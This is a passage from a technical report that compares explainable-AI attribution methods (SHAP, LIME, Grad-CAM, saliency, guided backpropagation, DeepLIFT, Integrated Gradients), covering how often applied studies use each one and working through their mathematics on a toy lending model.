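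Citation counts may understate SHAP's lead in actual use. SHAP has about 1.5 times as many citations as LIME on the personal website, but about seven times as many substantive uses in Wang and colleagues' business sample. This may be because a larger share of LIME's citations come from people who compare, criticise or improve it. Alternatively, the gap may arise because business researchers work mostly with tabular data, for which SHAP is especially convenient, in which case the ratio would be lower among people who work with images or text.

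The citation totals could instead overstate SHAP's lead in actual use. If 20% of SHAP's citations and 31% of LIME's came from papers that apply the method, each would have about 6,500 applications and the lead would disappear. Someone could check this without much work by reading a random sample of 400 citing papers for each method and recording why they cite it. That would estimate the share of real uses to within about five percentage points.

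## Which methods applied studies and practitioners use

Reviews of applied studies show actual use better than citation counts do, because reviewers record the methods each study used. Seven such reviews give useful counts. SHAP leads in most of the work on tabular data, while Grad-CAM, which is not one of the six methods in this report, is the most common on medical images.

### Counts from seven reviews

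Two of the reviews mostly cover tabular data. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) reviews 65 studies that applied machine learning to data on physical activity, diet, sleep and stress. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 studies on the care of people with life-limiting illnesses, most of which used electronic health records.

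Three reviews cover medical images. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh et al., 2026) includes 61 studies of dental X-rays, scans and photographs. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari et al., 2026) includes 127 studies on classifying photographs of the mouth. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata et al., 2026) includes 32 studies of three-dimensional scans such as MRI and CT.

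The remaining two reviews are broader. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 imaging studies with 16 on diagnosis and 10 on rehabilitation. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) is the only review from outside medicine. It covers work up to 2023 on remote sensing, which uses satellites and aircraft to collect data about the Earth's surface.

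| Data | Review | Studies with an explanation method | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle data in tables | Estrella and colleagues | 22 of 65 | 21 | 1 | – | – |
| Palliative care, mostly health records | Zaidi and colleagues | 61 of 121 | 9 | 1 | – | feature-importance rankings 45, counterfactuals 3 |
| Mixed health data | Aravindkumar and colleagues | 36 | 21 | about 11 | about 12 | – |
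| Dental images | Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 | 6 | 2 | 36, or 43 with variants | attention maps 9, saliency maps 4, Integrated Gradients 2 |
| Mouth photographs | Goodmaker and colleagues | 47 of 127 | 3 | 1 | 31 | attention maps 5, saliency maps 3 |
| 3D medical scans | Bhati and colleagues | 32 | 2 | – | 21 with variants | LRP 5, Integrated Gradients or saliency 4 |
| Remote sensing | Höhl and colleagues | – | over 94, with LIME and similar methods | in the SHAP figure | 72, with other backpropagation methods | perturbation methods 56 |

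A dash means there is no separate count. Where the third column has a single number, the reviewers accepted only studies with an explanation method, with one exception among the 3D scans. Attention maps show how strongly a network weights different parts of its input.

Al-Hammad and colleagues counted 76 uses of explanation methods in 61 studies, because ten studies used more than one method. Grad-CAM therefore accounts for 47% of the uses but appears in 59% of the studies. The remote sensing counts from Höhl and colleagues overlap for the same reason, so their sum is not the number of papers. Those counts are also for categories of methods. One category combines SHAP and LIME and is mainly SHAP, while another combines Grad-CAM with every method that works backwards through a network.

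Applied researchers' most common choice is often to use no explanation method. Counting only the studies that use one can therefore make a method look more widespread than it is. SHAP appears in only 32% of the 65 lifestyle studies, but in 95% of those that use an explanation method. Among studies of mouth photographs, Grad-CAM's share falls from 66% to 24% when those without an explanation method are included. In remote sensing, Höhl and colleagues found roughly 70 machine learning papers for every one about explanation.

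### Two answers about tables

SHAP appears in 21 of 22 lifestyle studies but only 9 of 61 palliative care studies, probably mostly because the reviewers counted different things. In the palliative care review, Zaidi and colleagues counted any technique that helps people interpret a model, including plain feature-importance rankings, which 45 studies reported. In the lifestyle review, Estrella and colleagues counted only specific XAI methods. The most common model in their studies was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and provides its own feature-importance ranking. Some of the 43 studies they recorded as using no XAI method may well have published such a ranking.

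Without the rankings, the palliative care studies contain 15 uses of an explanation method, 9 of which are SHAP. The age of these studies may explain some of the remaining difference, because they go back to 2015 and 37 of the 121 date from before 2021, when SHAP was much less well known.

A feature-importance ranking orders the features by their overall effect on a model. Each tree in a random forest repeatedly splits the training cases into two groups according to the value of one feature. One common measure of a feature's importance is how much more uniform in outcome its splits make the groups, added up over all the trees. The ranking describes the model as a whole, so it might show that age is the strongest predictor of death within six months, but not why the model gave one patient a high risk. The 45 rankings therefore serve a different purpose from the six methods, which explain individual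 predictions, and the researchers may not have needed such explanations.

### Why SHAP leads on tables

Four of the six methods can't be used on the models that people fit to tables. In the palliative care studies, 45 used random forests and 36 used gradient boosting, which also combines many decision trees. The output of a tree changes in steps. Suppose the bank's model were a single tree that rejects anyone who owes more than 20,000 euros. For an applicant who owes 25,000, a tiny change in debt doesn't change the score, so the slope for debt is zero, even though her debt is the only reason for the refusal.

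Saliency would give debt a score of zero here. Integrated Gradients would too, because it adds up slopes along a path, and the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT need the layers of a neural network, which a tree doesn't have, leaving LIME and SHAP as the only usable methods of the six.

SHAP is used more than LIME, even though both can explain the same models. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies and also found SHAP first and LIME second. They attribute SHAP's appeal partly to how well it suits tree-based models, and partly to its ability to explain both single predictions and the model as a whole. Tree SHAP, a version for tree models, estimates Shapley values quickly. These values explain single predictions, and averaging their absolute size for each feature over all patients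 ranks the features by their importance to the whole model.

Many researchers seem to want SHAP's ranking of features. For each lifestyle study, Estrella and colleagues could note which habits the published SHAP plots ranked near the top. In the dental review, only two of the 61 studies gave purely global explanations, and both used SHAP, so a study that uses SHAP may not have explained any individual decision to anyone.

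The type of model can affect the choice of explanation method more than the type of data does. Remote sensing works largely with images, yet more papers in the field use SHAP and similar methods than Grad-CAM and its relatives. Höhl and colleagues found that the papers using SHAP and similar methods mostly explained tree-based models, and more than 65% of these papers used no other category of explanation method. Researchers can apply a tree-based model such as a random forest to satellite images by first turning each image into a table, for example with one row per field and a column for the average brightness at each wavelength.

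Six of the seven reviews concern health, so their agreement is weak evidence about other fields. The business papers that Wang and colleagues collected also favour SHAP, but they involve the same kind of data.

### Grad-CAM's place beside the six

The order reverses for medical images. The three image reviews cover 140 studies that used an explanation method, assuming no study appears in more than one review. Of these, 95 used Grad-CAM or a close variant and 11 used SHAP. Some of the 11 may not have applied SHAP to pixels. Al-Hammad and colleagues recorded a feature-importance analysis for three of the six dental studies that used SHAP, which suggests that the features were measurements taken from the images.

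Grad-CAM explains convolutional networks, the standard type of image network for most of the past decade. Such a network passes an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, its *feature map*, which records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. To explain a score, such as the score for tooth decay, Grad-CAM takes four steps:

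1. It computes the slope of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. It averages the slopes within each map, which gives the map a single weight.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results and sets any negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image.

The grid before stretching is max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ), where Aₖ is the feature map of detector k and αₖ is its weight. Suppose one detector responds to dark cavities and has a weight of 2, while another responds to metal fillings and has a weight of −1. A cell where the cavity detector reads 0.9 and the filling detector reads 0 gets 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. A cell where only the filling detector responds, at 0.8, gets −0.8, which the max sets to zero. The heatmap therefore highlights the cavity but not the filling, even though the filling lowered the score.

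An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), took its weights from a particular arrangement of layers at the end of the network. Grad-CAM used gradients instead, so it didn't need that arrangement and was easy to add to existing models.

The drawback is the coarse grid. Bhati and colleagues give the example of a scan measuring 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in each direction. If the network halves the resolution four times, the last feature maps measure 8 cells each way. Each cell then covers 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 voxels, or about 4.1 cubic centimetres when a voxel is a millimetre wide. A small lesion, such as those in multiple sclerosis, could disappear inside one cell. Saliency and Integrated Gradients return a number for every voxel, although a sharper map isn't necessarily more faithful.

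Researchers accept this drawback for several reasons. Bhati and colleagues credit Grad-CAM's success to its simple implementation, its compatibility with convolutional networks and its broad software support. It also takes little compute, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Estimating a Shapley value for each of the about 2.1 million voxels in the same scan would be impractical, so SHAP users must first group the voxels into regions. A doctor can also quickly compare Grad-CAM's smooth blob with a lesion.

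Of the 36 dental studies that used Grad-CAM, 28 used no other explainability method. Al-Hammad and colleagues found no planned comparisons of methods in any of the studies they reviewed, and no tests of whether the explanations were faithful. Grad-CAM's wide use is therefore not evidence that it works better than other methods. Researchers in this field appear to pick it because it is the usual choice for images.

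Grad-CAM's lead also depends on researchers continuing to use convolutional networks, which appear in 115 of the 127 studies of mouth photographs. Transformers, the network type behind current language models, appear in 25, mostly from 2024 onwards. In remote sensing, researchers explain transformers almost exclusively through the network's internal representations, chiefly with attention maps. If medical imaging moves to transformers, researchers may use attention maps more and Grad-CAM less.

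Grad-CAM is currently the most used attribution method for medical images, so anyone who wants to know what radiologists are likely to see would do best to learn about it first.

### DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation under other names

The three image reviews report no study that chose DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation. Abbas and colleagues mention DeepLIFT only in a group of less common methods, alongside Integrated Gradients and LRP. Studies rarely state that they chose DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation, but they may use these methods slightly more often than they state.

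Studies that report SHAP may also be using DeepLIFT's approach. Deep SHAP, one of SHAP's estimators for neural networks, passes differences from reference inputs back through the layers as DeepLIFT does, then averages the results over many references. A researcher who runs it will normally report "SHAP values", and a reviewer will count the study under SHAP. Reviewers can similarly miss guided backpropagation when it is used in Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to sharpen it. They could also file guided backpropagation under "saliency maps", a label whose ambiguity already affects counts of survey mentions.

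The literature searches may have added to the shortage of studies using DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation, because neither search included these methods by name. Al-Hammad and colleagues searched for Grad-CAM, SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, and Bhati and colleagues for Grad-CAM, LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. The general search terms, such as "explainable", would still have found most studies that used the two missing methods, so this bias is probably small.

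A larger gap is that none of the seven reviews in the table focuses on genomics. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrated DeepLIFT on DNA sequences, where biologists want to know which letters influenced a neural network's output. A review of that field could rank DeepLIFT much higher. Hidden uses and fields the reviews don't cover might add dozens of studies to the totals for either method, but they are unlikely to bring it close to Grad-CAM in medical imaging.

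### What the software offers

Researchers mostly run these methods through free software libraries, so what the libraries include might explain which methods they choose. Captum, a library for the neural-network framework PyTorch, includes all six methods as well as Grad-CAM and LRP. The shap package, which grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, is built around Shapley values. It has an estimator for tree models, several that work with any model, and two for neural networks, one extending DeepLIFT and the other Integrated Gradients. It has no separate tools for saliency or guided backpropagation.

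Captum was already popular in 2022. For *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues searched GitHub in December of that year for toolkits that could evaluate explanations. They found 17, of which 12 were made only for evaluation and five were general explanation libraries that included some evaluation. Captum, one of the five, had the most stars, about 3,600, and top marks for maintenance, documentation and response to users. The 12 evaluation toolkits had about 600 stars between them. Stars are bookmarks and don't measure use, but these counts suggest that many more people were interested in Captum than in software for checking explanations.

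Availability alone can't explain which methods people choose. Researchers working on medical images rarely use Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or guided backpropagation, even though a Captum user can switch between them by changing a line or two of code. They also rarely use saliency, the simplest of the six methods to compute.

Convenience better explains the choice of method when the method comes with the model. A logistic regression, which 47 of the palliative care studies used, has a coefficient for each feature, and a random forest has an importance ranking. Researchers who use these models can report these results without installing explanation software, which probably accounts for many of the 45 rankings. The tree estimator in the shap package is almost as convenient because it works directly on the popular kinds of tree model.

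Demand for a method can also lead programmers to write software for it. Bhati and colleagues say that M3D-CAM, a tool for producing three-dimensional activation maps, supported the spread of such maps in medical imaging. But the first study in their collection to use the maps dates from 2018, before the tool existed. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing how often studies used a method before and after a major library added it. The reviews don't attempt this, and it would be difficult because they include few studies from each year.

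### What language-processing experts report

Counts of published studies leave out people who use explanation methods at work but never publish. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 natural language processing experts in nine countries between December 2023 and September 2024. Their table of participants lists ten from industry and five from universities, although a later passage gives nine and six. They asked each person which explanation methods they used and why, how satisfied they were, and what difficulties they had.

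Eleven of the 15 interviewees were not very satisfied with the methods they had. They wanted explanations to be simple and faithful to the model, and they found it hard to judge whether an explanation was good. They also disagreed about what "explainability" means. So even among specialists, using a method is weak evidence that the user thinks well of it, since some probably use what they have because they lack anything better.

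The sample is small and far from random. Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 people, whom they found through earlier contacts, referrals and sites such as LinkedIn. Fourteen agreed to take part, and an interviewee referred the fifteenth. Even if the sample were random, 11 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share from about half to nearly nine tenths. Because everyone invited had experience with explainability, the interviews can't show how many language engineers use no explanation method.

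The study's design may also have made practice look more like the research literature than it is. Dhaini and colleagues sorted the interviewees' answers into categories taken from earlier publications, and they name SHAP, LIME and gradient-based methods as popular in research on language. An engineer who deletes a sentence from the input and checks how the output changes is doing something close to LIME, but might not call it that or think of it as an explanation method.

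### Large language models

All six methods were designed for models with a fixed set of inputs and a single score to explain. A large language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Anyone applying one of these methods to a language model must first decide what counts as a feature and what counts as the prediction.

The features of a text can be tokens, words, sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. A single token often means little. Removing half of a long surname produces nonsense, for example, although removing "not" from a contract can reverse the meaning of a clause. Larger units leave fewer scores to compute and read, but a paragraph's score doesn't show which word in it mattered.

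For the prediction, a common choice is the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer it gave:

log P(answer) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. The sum turns a long text into one number, which an attribution method can divide among the parts of the prompt. However, a user may only want to know where one wrong date in the answer came from. Explaining every output token separately keeps that detail, but a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer then give a million attributions (2,000 × 500). These still leave out the effect of earlier output tokens, which are also inputs to the model and number 499 by the last token of the answer.

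Methods that work by altering the input require a lot of computation when the input is long. One way to estimate Shapley values is to add the features one by one in random order and record how the output changes each time. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, each order takes about 2,000 runs of the model, so 100 orders take 200,000 runs. If each run processes up to 2,500 tokens of prompt and answer, explaining one answer could require processing 500 million tokens. Treating each of the prompt's 20 paragraphs as one feature reduces this to 2,000 runs and 5 million tokens, which is practical for an investigation but not for every reply of a busy chatbot.

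Explaining an answer takes even more computation if the model's provider returns only the text, without the probabilities. The investigator must then generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Since these models usually choose their words partly at random, answers differ even when the prompt stays the same. Generating ten answers for each altered prompt to average out this randomness takes ten times as much computation.

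Gradient methods avoid much of this computation, because one backward pass computes slopes for every input token at once. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs about 50 passes to explain one output score, whether the prompt has 20 tokens or 2,000, although each pass takes longer on a longer prompt. But gradient methods require the model's weights, which the companies behind many leading models don't release. They also need an extra step to produce one number per token, because the network represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A small change to one of these numbers doesn't correspond to any change in the text.

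Applied research has barely begun to use attribution here. Zaidi and colleagues cite five palliative care studies that used large language models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, mainly to find information in clinical notes. Four of the five reported no explanation technique. The reviewers list the fifth among studies that used models people can read directly, so its explanation may not concern the language model.

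Researchers who study the inside of language models also apply gradient attribution to internal components, such as single units, to estimate how much each contributed to the output. The direct test is to run the model on two prompts, such as one about France and one about Italy, copy a component's activation from the second run into the first, and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component, and a large model has millions.

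A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single backward pass:

effect ≈ slope × (activation in the second run − activation in the first run)

The second run is the baseline. Like any estimate based on slopes, this one can be inaccurate when the output doesn't change linearly between the two activations. One remedy is to average the slope over several points between them, which is Integrated Gradients applied to the network's internal activations.

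Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, also uses backward passes to measure how internal parts of a model influence one another. It replaces some of the model's layers with an approximation whose units tend to represent recognisable concepts, then graphs their effects. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included units for Texas linking "Dallas" to "Austin". Ranking the words in the prompt could not have shown this step because "Texas" was not in the prompt.

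## How saliency, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients work

All four methods work backwards from a neural network's output to its inputs. They treat units such as the ReLU differently, so their results can differ even when the network has only one ReLU. The table shows each method's results for the lender's function, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings. The two applications are (1, 0.5), which scores 1, and a weaker one, (0.2, 0.3), which scores 0.5. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients use the baseline (0, 0), which scores 0.

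| Method | At (1, 0.5) | At (0.2, 0.3) | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.2, 0.3) | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.2, 0.3) | usually 20 to 300 of each |

The function is easier to follow as a tiny network with three steps:

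1. h = 1 − x₁ − x₂, the security that is still missing;
2. r = max(0, h), the ReLU, which treats a surplus of security as a shortfall of zero;
3. f = 1 − r, the score.

### Saliency

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a network's score for a class such as "dog". For a simple model this would be easy. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w · I + b, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

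S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The weights are now the gradient at that image. Turning them into a heatmap takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Run one backward pass from that class's score, which gives a slope for each pixel in each colour channel.
3. Drop the signs of the slopes.
4. Keep the largest of the three colour values for each pixel.

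A pixel with slopes of 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue therefore gets 0.5. The heatmap shows that the score is sensitive to this pixel, but not that more green would lower it. Some versions of the method keep the signs.

The calculation needs one forward and one backward pass. For their published heatmaps, Simonyan and colleagues averaged the results for ten cropped and mirrored copies of each image, which requires ten times as many passes.

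They expected the pixels with the largest slopes to lie on the object, because these pixels need to change least to affect the score most. To check this, they used the heatmaps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. They took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, then used a standard colour-based program to outline the object. They needed the program because a heatmap may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. Their entry had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but unlike the winner it had learned only from image labels, not object locations. The result shows that the slopes carry information about location, but not that the network relied on the highlighted pixels more than on others.

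The user has to choose which output to explain. Many networks end with a *softmax*, which converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has fallen, so its gradient mixes evidence for "dog" with evidence against other classes. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the scores before the softmax. They gave this reason when describing their image-generating technique, but it applies equally to saliency.

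### Saturation

At (0.2, 0.3), h = 0.5, so the lender's ReLU is on. The slope of f with respect to r is −1, that of r with respect to h is 1, and that of h with respect to each input is −1. Their product is 1, so saliency gives (1, 1). At (1, 0.5), which is the better application, h = −0.5 and the ReLU is off. The slope of r with respect to h is then 0, so saliency gives (0, 0), crediting neither input.

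This problem is called *saturation*. A feature has already had its full effect, so a small change to it no longer changes the score, and its slope is zero. Saliency correctly shows that a slightly higher income would leave the score at 1. But it can't explain why the application scored 1 rather than 0, because the slope at the end point contains no information about what produced the increase.

A common variant called *gradient × input* multiplies each slope by the value of its feature, but this doesn't solve the problem. At (0.2, 0.3) it gives (0.2, 0.3), which adds up to the score of 0.5. At (1, 0.5) both slopes are zero, so it gives (0, 0) again.

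Saturation is more misleading when it affects only the most important features, because there is no heatmap of zeros to alert the user. Suppose the lender also added 0.01 to the score for each year at the same address. For the applicant at (1, 0.5), the slope for years would be 0.01 and the other two slopes would be 0. Saliency would rank years at the address first, even if she had lived there for one year and it had added only 0.01 to a score of 1.01. Sundararajan and colleagues blame this effect for gradients that highlight irrelevant parts of a photograph, and give a picture of a fireboat as an example.

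Saturation at the end of a network is less serious. Many models with a yes-or-no output finish with a *sigmoid*, a curve that converts any score y into a probability p between 0 and 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A confident prediction therefore has small slopes, but the sigmoid shrinks them all by the same factor, so the ranking of the features doesn't change. The user can also avoid the shrinkage by explaining y instead of p. Explaining y doesn't help with a ReLU in the middle of the network, which can change the ranking by removing one feature's slope and leaving another's intact.

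Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the slopes over many copies of the input with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey say it removes much of the graininess of saliency heatmaps. It helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input to a part of the function that still slopes. At (1, 0.5), the noise would have to lower income and savings by more than 0.5 in total, a large change to the application the method is supposed to explain.

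### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see which patterns the units in the higher layers of their network respond to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had already introduced a tool for this, the deconvolutional network, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It sends one unit's activity back down through the layers to produce a picture of whatever in the image activated that unit. To undo *max-pooling*, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a layer, it needs a record of where each maximum was.

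Springenberg and colleagues' network contained no max-pooling, so it had no such record. Without one, deconvolution gave clear pictures for the lowest layers but nothing recognisable for the higher ones. They attribute this to units high in the network responding to many versions of a pattern, such as a face at different angles. No single picture represents all the versions, so the method has to use information about the particular image.

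Ordinary backpropagation does use such information, because it blocks the signal at every ReLU that was off for that image. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two approaches. Let z be the value that a ReLU receives on the forward pass and g the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass. The three methods then differ only in when they let g through:

- backpropagation: if z > 0;
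- deconvolution: if g > 0;
- guided backpropagation: if z > 0 and g > 0.

In all other cases the signal becomes zero. At (0.2, 0.3), the lender's ReLU receives z = 0.5, which meets the condition on z, but the signal from above is −1 because the score falls as r rises. Guided backpropagation therefore returns (0, 0), although the true gradient is (1, 1). At (1, 0.5), both conditions fail. Because the signal from above is always negative, the method returns (0, 0) for every possible application to this lender.

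Springenberg and colleagues discard negative signals because these come from units that reduce the activity they want to visualise. What remains should be the evidence in favour, but the rule can remove some of that evidence too. In the lender's function, income raises the score by reducing a shortfall, so its positive effect consists of two negative links, and the rule stops the signal at the ReLU between them. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, explains that a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output through active ReLUs, with a positive slope at every link.

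Evidence against an output can vanish as well. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

At (3, 1) the output is 1, and raising x₂ would lower it. The gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), and it assigns zero to x₂ at every other point too. If x₂ were a symptom that counted against a diagnosis, a doctor would never see it in the explanation.

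Guided backpropagation returns what Springenberg and colleagues call an "imputed" version of the gradient. Its values are not slopes, so a user can't multiply one by a small change in a pixel to predict the change in the output. The values also don't add up to any particular quantity.

Guided backpropagation takes the same amount of computation as saliency, but the software has to replace the backward rule at every ReLU. The user chooses which output or internal unit to explain and how to combine the colour channels. The user can also multiply the result by the input, which Shrikumar and colleagues found worked better than the plain version on DNA sequences.

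To give deconvolution a fair chance, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network and also tried a different network that had used max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave sharper, cleaner pictures than deconvolution in both. But they judged the pictures by eye, and a picture can be sharp because it reproduces the edges in the photograph, regardless of what the network has learned. Later tests with randomised weights strengthened the suspicion that this happens with guided backpropagation.

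### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to give credit to features whose slope is zero while still using only one backward pass. They replaced slopes, which describe tiny changes, with differences between two complete runs of the network, one on the baseline and one on the input. For the lender, the two runs give these values:

| Quantity | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (1, 0.5) | Difference |
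|---|---|---|---|
| Income, x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Savings, x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| r = max(0, h) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| f = 1 − r | 0 | 1 | 1 |

DeepLIFT requires the contributions to every unit to add up to that unit's difference. If t is a unit, Δt its difference and C(xᵢ, t) the contribution of xᵢ to it, then

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

The *multiplier* of xᵢ for t is the contribution per unit of difference, m(xᵢ, t) = C(xᵢ, t) / Δxᵢ. It plays the same part as a slope, but over the whole distance from the baseline. Multipliers also combine in the same way as slopes. To get from an input xᵢ to an output z through a layer of units yⱼ, one multiplies along each route and adds up the routes:

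m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) × m(yⱼ, z)

With this chain rule, a single backward pass is enough. Shrikumar and colleagues give separate rules for setting the multipliers for weighted sums and for units such as the ReLU.

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. Any constant term cancels because it is the same in both runs. The lender's multiplier from each input to h is −1, and so is its multiplier from r to f.

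For a nonlinear unit with one input, the *Rescale* rule divides the difference in output by the difference in input. For the lender's ReLU this gives −1 / −1.5 = 2/3, whereas the slope is 0. The multiplier from each input to the score is then −1 × 2/3 × −1 = 2/3. Multiplying by the input differences gives income 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 and savings 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, which add up to the score's full increase of 1. The input differences total 1.5 but the score rises by only 1, so each unit of income or savings is credited with 2/3 of a unit of the increase.

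Using differences from a baseline also avoids sudden jumps in credit. For example, the ReLU max(0, x − 10) outputs 0 at x = 9.99, and gradient × input assigns x no credit. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the slope is now 1, so gradient × input assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the constant term. With a baseline of 0, Rescale assigns x a credit of 0.01 at the same point. When a unit's input barely differs from its baseline value, Rescale's division becomes unstable, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the slope instead.

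Rescale can still miss interactions between features. Suppose a lender counts income only up to the amount of the applicant's savings, so the score is min(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is income and x₂ is savings. A network can compute this as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). For the application (1, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0), the score is 0.5. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 0.5, so its multiplier is 1. Savings get the full 0.5. Income gets 1 from the direct term and −1 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, even though the score would be 0 without any income.

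The *RevealCancel* rule deals with this case by treating positive and negative influences on a unit separately. Here income pushes the ReLU's input up by 1 and savings push it down by 0.5. The rule measures the effect of each push twice, once on its own and once after the other, and averages the two:

- The upward push raises the ReLU's output by 1 on its own, and by 0.5 after the downward push. The average is 0.75.
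- The downward push changes nothing on its own, because the output is already 0, and lowers it by 0.5 after the upward push. The average is −0.25.

Income therefore gets 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and savings also get 0.25. For the original lender, both inputs push h in the same direction, so there are no opposing contributions to separate, and RevealCancel gives the same attributions as Rescale, (2/3, 1/3).

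Rescale sometimes works better than RevealCancel. If a ReLU stays off because its input is only noise, Rescale passes nothing through it, while RevealCancel may give credit to the positive part of the noise. Shrikumar and colleagues saw signs of this with simulated DNA, in which they had planted short patterns that certain proteins recognise. They got less noise when they used Rescale in the network's two pattern-detecting layers and RevealCancel in the later layer that combined the results than when they used RevealCancel everywhere. But on handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. There is no firm guidance on which rule to use in which layers for a new kind of data.

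The choice of output matters more for DeepLIFT than for saliency, because the contributions have to add up to the output's difference from its baseline value. Consider a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ with the baseline (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is practically 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. At (100, 100) the probability is still practically 1, but each input gets 0.25, so x₁ gets half as much credit even though its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the sum before the sigmoid. With a softmax, they explain the class scores and subtract from each contribution its average over all classes. If a pixel contributes 4 to "dog", 3 to "cat" and −1 to "car", the average is 2 and the adjusted contributions are 2, 1 and −3. The pixel therefore does little to distinguish a dog from a cat.

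DeepLIFT needs a forward and a backward pass for each input, plus a forward pass for the baseline, whose results the user can reuse for other inputs. Its main drawback is that every kind of layer needs a rule. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues regarded recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and units that take a maximum as open problems. Transformers multiply signals by one another, and the 2017 paper has no rule for this, so software that applies DeepLIFT to transformers has to add its own.

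### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted to give credit to saturated features, but they objected to rules that depend on how a network arranges its calculation, as DeepLIFT's do. They kept true gradients and collected them along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α gives the position on a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The integral is the average slope for feature i along this line, and the formula multiplies it by the feature's change from baseline to input.

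For the lender, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) consists of the points (α, 0.5α), where h = 1 − 1.5α. The ReLU is on as long as h is positive, which means until α = 2/3. Both slopes are 1 up to that point and 0 after it, so each integral is

∫₀^(2/3) 1 dα + ∫_(2/3)^1 0 dα = 2/3

Integrated Gradients attributes 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 to income and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 to savings. Saliency uses only the slope at α = 1, where the score is flat, while Integrated Gradients also includes the slopes from where the score was still rising.

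The result equals DeepLIFT's because this network has a single ReLU that receives a weighted sum. The average slope along the line therefore equals the ratio of the two differences in the Rescale rule. With several layers of ReLUs, the two methods can give different answers.

The straight line is also a choice, and other paths can give different attributions. Raising income first would give (1, 0), and raising savings first would give (0.5, 0.5). The total is 1 for any path between the same two points. The straight line raises both features together, and Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as the simplest path and the one that treats interchangeable features alike. Among later variants, Guided Integrated Gradients uses a path that depends on the slopes along the way, and Blur Integrated Gradients moves from a heavily blurred copy of an image to the original.

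For a real network, nobody can work out the integral by hand. A program computes the slopes at m evenly spaced points and averages them:

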